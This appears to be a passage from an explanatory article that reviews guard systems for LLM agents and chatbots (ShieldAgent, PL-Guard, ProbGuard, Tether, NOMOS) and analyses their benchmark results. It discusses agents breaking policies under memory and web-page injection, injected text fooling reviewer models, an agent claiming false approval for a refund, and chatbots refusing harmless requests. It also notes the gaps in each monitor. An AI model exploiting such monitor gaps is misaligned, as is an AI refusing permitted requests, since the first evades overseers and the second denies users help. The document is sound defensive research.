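ShieldAgent starts from policy documents. GPT-4o splits a document into separate policies, each with its definitions, scope and source, and rewrites them as logical rules. This one comes from the handbook of GitLab, a software company:

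```
(is_confidential_data and not user_authorized) implies not delete_data
```

The rules can include operators such as "always" and "until" from linear temporal logic, so they can refer to the order of events.

Many extracted rules are too vague to check. ShieldAgent looks for these by comparing the descriptions of predicates, assuming that a predicate resembling many others is probably vague. GPT-4o then makes the rule more concrete or splits it into smaller ones, and in a second step merges duplicates. The two steps alternate until nothing changes or the budget runs out. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts may review the outcome, but the method doesn't require it, so a rule with a missing condition could go into use unreviewed.

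When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the circuit in which it stores the rules for that action. A language model plans how to check the rules' conditions. It can search the agent's history, ask yes-or-no questions of a smaller model trained for this purpose, or call a moderation service. ShieldAgent then marks each condition as true or false, and program code determines which rules the action would break. Marking the conditions this way discards any uncertainty about them before the Markov logic is applied, so a condition that the model thought barely more likely than not counts the same as one it was sure of.

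### What is left for the Markov logic?

ShieldAgent's verdict depends on what Chen and colleagues call the relative safety condition. An action counts as safe if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where both probabilities assume the same true-or-false conditions, and the operator chooses ε.

Suppose the GitLab rule has weight 2 and no other rule applies. If the data is confidential and the user hasn't authorised the deletion, deleting it breaks the rule and keeping it doesn't. The world with the deletion has probability 0.119 and the world without it has probability 0.881, a difference of −0.762. If the user has authorised the deletion, both worlds satisfy the rule and the difference is 0. With ε = 0, ShieldAgent therefore blocks exactly those deletions that break the rule. Any positive weight would give the same verdicts, as would a one-line Datalog rule with no weight.

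The weights matter only if ε is negative, which lets minor violations pass. With ε = −0.3, an action that breaks one rule of weight 0.5 has a difference of −0.245, and ShieldAgent allows it. An action that breaks two such rules has a difference of −0.462, and ShieldAgent blocks it. If all the rules are bans, this is equivalent to comparing the total weight of the broken rules with a cut-off. That can be sensible when a language model has extracted some of the rules wrongly, but it has little to do with the probability of a violation.

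ShieldAgent also has "physical" rules that connect conditions to each other, such as "private data is red data" (red is one of GitLab's data classes). Chen and colleagues expect these rules to make up for wrongly judged conditions. But if a rule doesn't mention the action, its truth is the same whether or not the action is taken, so it can't make the action more or less probable than its absence. In R2-Guard, rules of this kind brought most of the improvement because the classifiers' probabilities could still change. In ShieldAgent, the conditions are already fixed, so the rules can't correct them.

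ShieldAgent learns the weights from labelled runs. Training penalises a run if the difference between the two probabilities is negative for a safe action or positive for an unsafe one. As printed, the formula gives no penalty when every weight is zero, although ShieldAgent would then allow every action at ε = 0. The learned weights presumably depend on random starting values and on when training stops. Chen and colleagues prefer learned weights to hard rules because some extracted rules are inaccurate and would cause many false alarms.

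### How well did ShieldAgent do?

The team built its own benchmark of 3,110 recorded runs in six web environments, including an online shop, a forum and GitLab. Half of the runs comply with all policies. In the other half, an attack on the agent's memory or on a web page made the agent break at least one. Human annotators checked the labels. The figures below are averages over the two kinds of attack:

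| Method | Correct verdicts | False alarms on safe runs | Broken rules identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one question about the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o, one question per rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% |
| GuardAgent, an earlier guard | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% |

ShieldAgent is clearly the best of the four. Because safe and unsafe runs are equally common, its figures imply it missed about 13% of the unsafe ones.

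We can't tell how much the Markov logic contributed, because none of the comparisons removes only the weights. ShieldAgent identifies the broken rules before it applies any weights, so the 90.1% reflects how well it extracts rules and checks conditions. The lower rate of false alarms might come from the weights, but it might equally come from the specially trained models, the search tools, the memory of earlier checks, or checking only the relevant rules. A simple test would keep ShieldAgent's true-or-false judgments and, without the weights, block any action judged to break a rule.

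ShieldAgent's verdicts were correct in 91.1% of cases on ST-WebAgentBench, 94.1% on VWA-Adv and 86.9% on AgentHarm. The best alternative reached 84.0%, 90.3% and 78.4%. These existing benchmarks originally contained only instructions for agents, so Chen and colleagues added the policies and the recorded runs themselves. According to a caption, the detailed AgentHarm figures "have been slightly perturbed", by 0.1 in alternating directions, without explanation. This is odd, but the changes are too small to explain ShieldAgent's lead.

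Recorded runs show only whether a guard recognises violations. The team also let ShieldAgent accompany a working agent, check each step and give feedback. Among the tasks the agent completed, the share that complied with the policies was:

| Environment | Agent alone | With GuardAgent | With ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |
| Content management | 53.2% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
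| Reddit | 45.9% | 54.8% | 60.2% |
| GitLab | 22.8% | 36.1% | 50.7% |
| Maps | 67.9% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| Customer records | 36.0% | 40.6% | 55.9% |

ShieldAgent helped in every test, but on average more than a third of the completed tasks still broke a policy, partly because it gave the agent advice, which the agent could follow badly. A reference monitor avoids this problem by refusing to run forbidden calls, at least when it can establish exactly the facts a rule depends on.

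### PL-Guard

PL-Guard keeps the probabilities that ShieldAgent discards, but Chatterji and colleagues built it for a chatbot, not an agent. The chatbot first drafts an answer, and a language model's scores for 16 predicates about the request and the draft become probabilistic facts. Eight ProbLog rules describe unsafe answers, and five describe needless refusals. For example:

```
unsafe_cyber_steps     :- prompt_cyber_abuse, response_steps.
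over_refusal_education :- prompt_benign_education, response_refuses.
```

If any unsafe-answer rule has a probability above 0.5, PL-Guard recommends refusing or rewriting. Otherwise, if any refusal rule is above 0.5, it recommends a helpful answer. If neither applies, it recommends keeping the draft. The chatbot then writes the final answer, but it may not follow the recommendation.

In one test, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the chatbot drafted a refusal. The language model gave a probability of 0.867 that the draft was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. ProbLog multiplied these to get 0.539, just over the threshold, so PL-Guard recommended answering, and the chatbot did.

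All 13 rules have two conditions, so ProbLog contributes only 13 multiplications to the verdict, which an ordinary program could do in a few lines. Multiplying also assumes that the two judgments are independent, although the same model makes both after reading the same text. If the model gives each condition a probability of 0.7, the product is 0.49 and PL-Guard does nothing, but the true probability that both hold could be as high as 0.7.

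ProbLog could also have combined the eight rules into one probability that the answer is unsafe. Chatterji and colleagues decided against this because many low probabilities can combine into a high one. Eight independent rules with a probability of 0.1 each would give a combined probability of 0.57. The researchers regard this increase as a side effect of dividing a policy into many rules.

If the eight probabilities were right, however, 0.57 would be the correct risk and the draft should not go out. The decision not to combine the scores makes sense mainly because they are uncalibrated, so a sum of small scores may be mostly error. PL-Guard thus gives up what seemed the best reason to use ProbLog, its ability to combine several uncertain grounds for concern.

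### What PL-Guard's results show

The test was XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 harmful ones. Phi-3, a language model from 2024 with 14 billion parameters, served as the chatbot and as the judge of the predicates. A different model, from the Qwen family, marked the final answers:

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
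| Chatbot alone | 22.0% (44 of 200) | 2.0% (5 of 250) |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% (0 of 200) | 33.2% (83 of 250) |
| Model judge | 6.0% (12 of 200) | 5.2% (13 of 250) |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% (1 of 200) | 14.4% (36 of 250) |

The model judge in the third row reads the whole policy and gives one verdict on the chatbot's draft answer, with an explanation. The chatbot then revises the answer. PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers than the judge but caused 23 more needless refusals. Chatterji and colleagues consider the judge the best balanced of the four and describe PL-Guard as the choice for someone who cares more about safety.

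PL-Guard may simply be stricter than the judge. The team tried only one threshold, and raising it for the unsafe-answer rules might have produced results much like the judge's. The measured rates are also uncertain because they depend on how the answers are marked. A cruder method, which looks for phrases such as "I cannot", put the judge's rate of harmful answers at 38.5% instead of 6.0% and PL-Guard's rate of needless refusals at 34.0% instead of 14.4%. The team considers this method too brittle to rely on.

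An ablation compared four versions of the policy:

| Predicates | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Increasing the number of predicates from four to 16 prevented three harmful answers and five needless refusals. These numbers are small, and the versions with more predicates also have more rules and involve asking the model more questions, so the ablation can't separate the effect of the logic from that of the questions. A more informative test would feed the same 16 scores into a simple classifier, or give the model judge its own answers to the 16 questions before it decides.

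PL-Guard's mistakes are easier to trace, as in the case of the official record. This comes from asking separate questions and writing down the answers. The rules add a record of how those answers led to the verdict, and an operator can edit the rules without retraining a model.

### Predicting violations with a Markov chain

Probability can also describe what an agent is likely to do next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely an agent is to break a rule later if it carries on as usual. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving is harmless at first, but a monitor that reacts only once the rule is broken may be too late to prevent a fire.

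ProbGuard describes each moment by a few true-or-false predicates, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination is a state, and ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, which gives a probability of about 0.17. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. A Markov chain has no weighted rules and, despite the similar name, has little in common with Markov logic.

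To see how the chain gives a prediction, suppose the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on. It turns the stove off with probability 0.7 and leaves with probability 0.3. Once away, it comes back in time with probability 0.8 and stays away too long with probability 0.2. If *k* is the risk of an eventual violation from the kitchen and *a* is the risk once the robot is away, then:

```
k = 0.3 × a
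a = 0.2 + 0.8 × k
```

The solution is *k* ≈ 0.08 and *a* ≈ 0.26, so the probability of staying safe is about 0.92 while the robot is in the kitchen and about 0.74 once it leaves. If an operator requires a probability of at least 0.9, ProbGuard would give no warning in the kitchen but would intervene once the robot leaves. It can halt the robot or add a warning to the language model's prompt.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini:

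| Response | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting at 0.9 cut unsafe runs by 94%, but also completed tasks by 82%. Random halting would have reduced both by the same percentage, so ProbGuard's predictions were only somewhat better than chance at identifying dangerous runs. Warnings worked much better, cutting unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by only 20%, presumably because the agent could change its plan and continue. None of the reported comparisons tests whether giving the same warning at every step, without any prediction, would have worked as well.

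ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. It warned before every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.7 seconds ahead. But the earliest warnings came at a threshold of 0.7, where it raised a false alarm in every safe run. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.8 seconds ahead.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues based the predictions on only 30 runs per task. Formally guaranteeing that the household predictions are within 0.1 of the truth, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. ProbGuard also adds 1 to the count of every possible transition so that it doesn't treat unseen transitions as impossible. If a state occurred 30 times and one of its three possible successors never followed, that successor still gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. With so few runs, some of the predicted risk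 may come from this correction.

More data also wouldn't help if the predicates left out something important. The chain predicts from the current state alone, so if no predicate records that the agent has read a salary file, the prediction can't take that into account. An injected instruction causes a different problem, because it makes the agent behave unlike the runs ProbGuard learned from. The method seems better suited to catching an agent's recurring mistakes than to stopping attacks, and it complements a data-flow policy more than it replaces one.

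### What runs in production?

Commercial agents seem to rely on other checks. According to Sistla and colleagues, many production systems have a second language model review each command before it runs. The reviewer can assess what a command is for, but it gives no guarantee, and injected text may fool both the reviewer and the agent.

The alternative they describe is a deterministic reference monitor built into a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent works. Their examples include Amazon's Cedar and the OpenShell framework, which check each action against a list of what the policy permits without considering earlier actions. In Tether's example, where an agent copies a sensitive inventory over a harmless report, these monitors would treat the uploads before and after the copy the same way. Other monitors, including one from Amazon Web Services, do keep a history of events. But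 they attach no lasting labels to files, so their policies can trace data only through a fixed number of steps, as Sistla and colleagues point out. The recursive Datalog rule for `secret` can trace data through any number of steps.

Newer research systems, such as FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues, and Tether, from Google DeepMind, add this kind of tracking and are still deterministic. Tether runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system, observes which files it reads and writes, and holds back any network requests. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and sends the requests. Otherwise, it discards both. Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to model commands by hand, but Tether doesn't require this because it observes what a script does instead of predicting it.

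Sistla and colleagues tested Tether with a single policy on two benchmarks for coding agents. It blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes attacks through databases or background programs, whose data flows Tether can't follow in detail, although it can block all contact with them. It also excludes attacks that differ from harmless behavior only in meaning. A monitor would need a semantic predicate to catch those, so these results don't suggest that semantic predicates are unnecessary.

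*NOMOS* (2026) similarly compiles written policies into deterministic checks on tool calls. The checks take microseconds. They use only facts from real tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get a refund approved by claiming that the manager has agreed.

Alaia Solko-Breslin, who led the work on worst-case probability bounds, is also one of Tether's developers. The two approaches could be combined, with Tether tracking where the data goes and a probabilistic program handling uncertainty about which files are sensitive.

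There appears to be no public account of a company using ProbLog, Markov logic or probabilistic Datalog to control agents in production. Companies often keep their safeguards confidential, so such a system may still exist. If none does, we can only infer why, but several reasons seem likely.

The rules that companies most want to enforce, such as who may approve a refund, are mostly exact, and companies already have software for them. For the remaining rules, someone can set up a model judge in an afternoon by writing a paragraph of instructions. A probabilistic policy needs a list of predicates, labelled examples to calibrate each one, and an estimate of how their errors are related. Nobody has yet shown that this extra work leads to fewer violations for the same number of blocked calls.

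A risk threshold may also be hard to defend. An administrator can easily explain that the monitor blocked an email because the attachment was marked secret. It is harder to explain why the monitor blocked an email with a risk of 0.31 but allowed one with a risk of 0.29, particularly if the second turns out to be the leak. A deterministic monitor with a fallible classifier also lets some violations through, but a company that sets a threshold of 2% acknowledges in writing that it accepts them.

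Maintenance is probably another obstacle. When a supplier updates a classifier, its scores can shift and change a probabilistic policy's verdicts, even though nobody has changed a rule. A company would have to recalibrate after each update. Timing is probably also a factor. ProbLog and Markov logic are old, but PL-Guard and the worst-case bounds for agents both date from 2026, so companies have had little time to try them.
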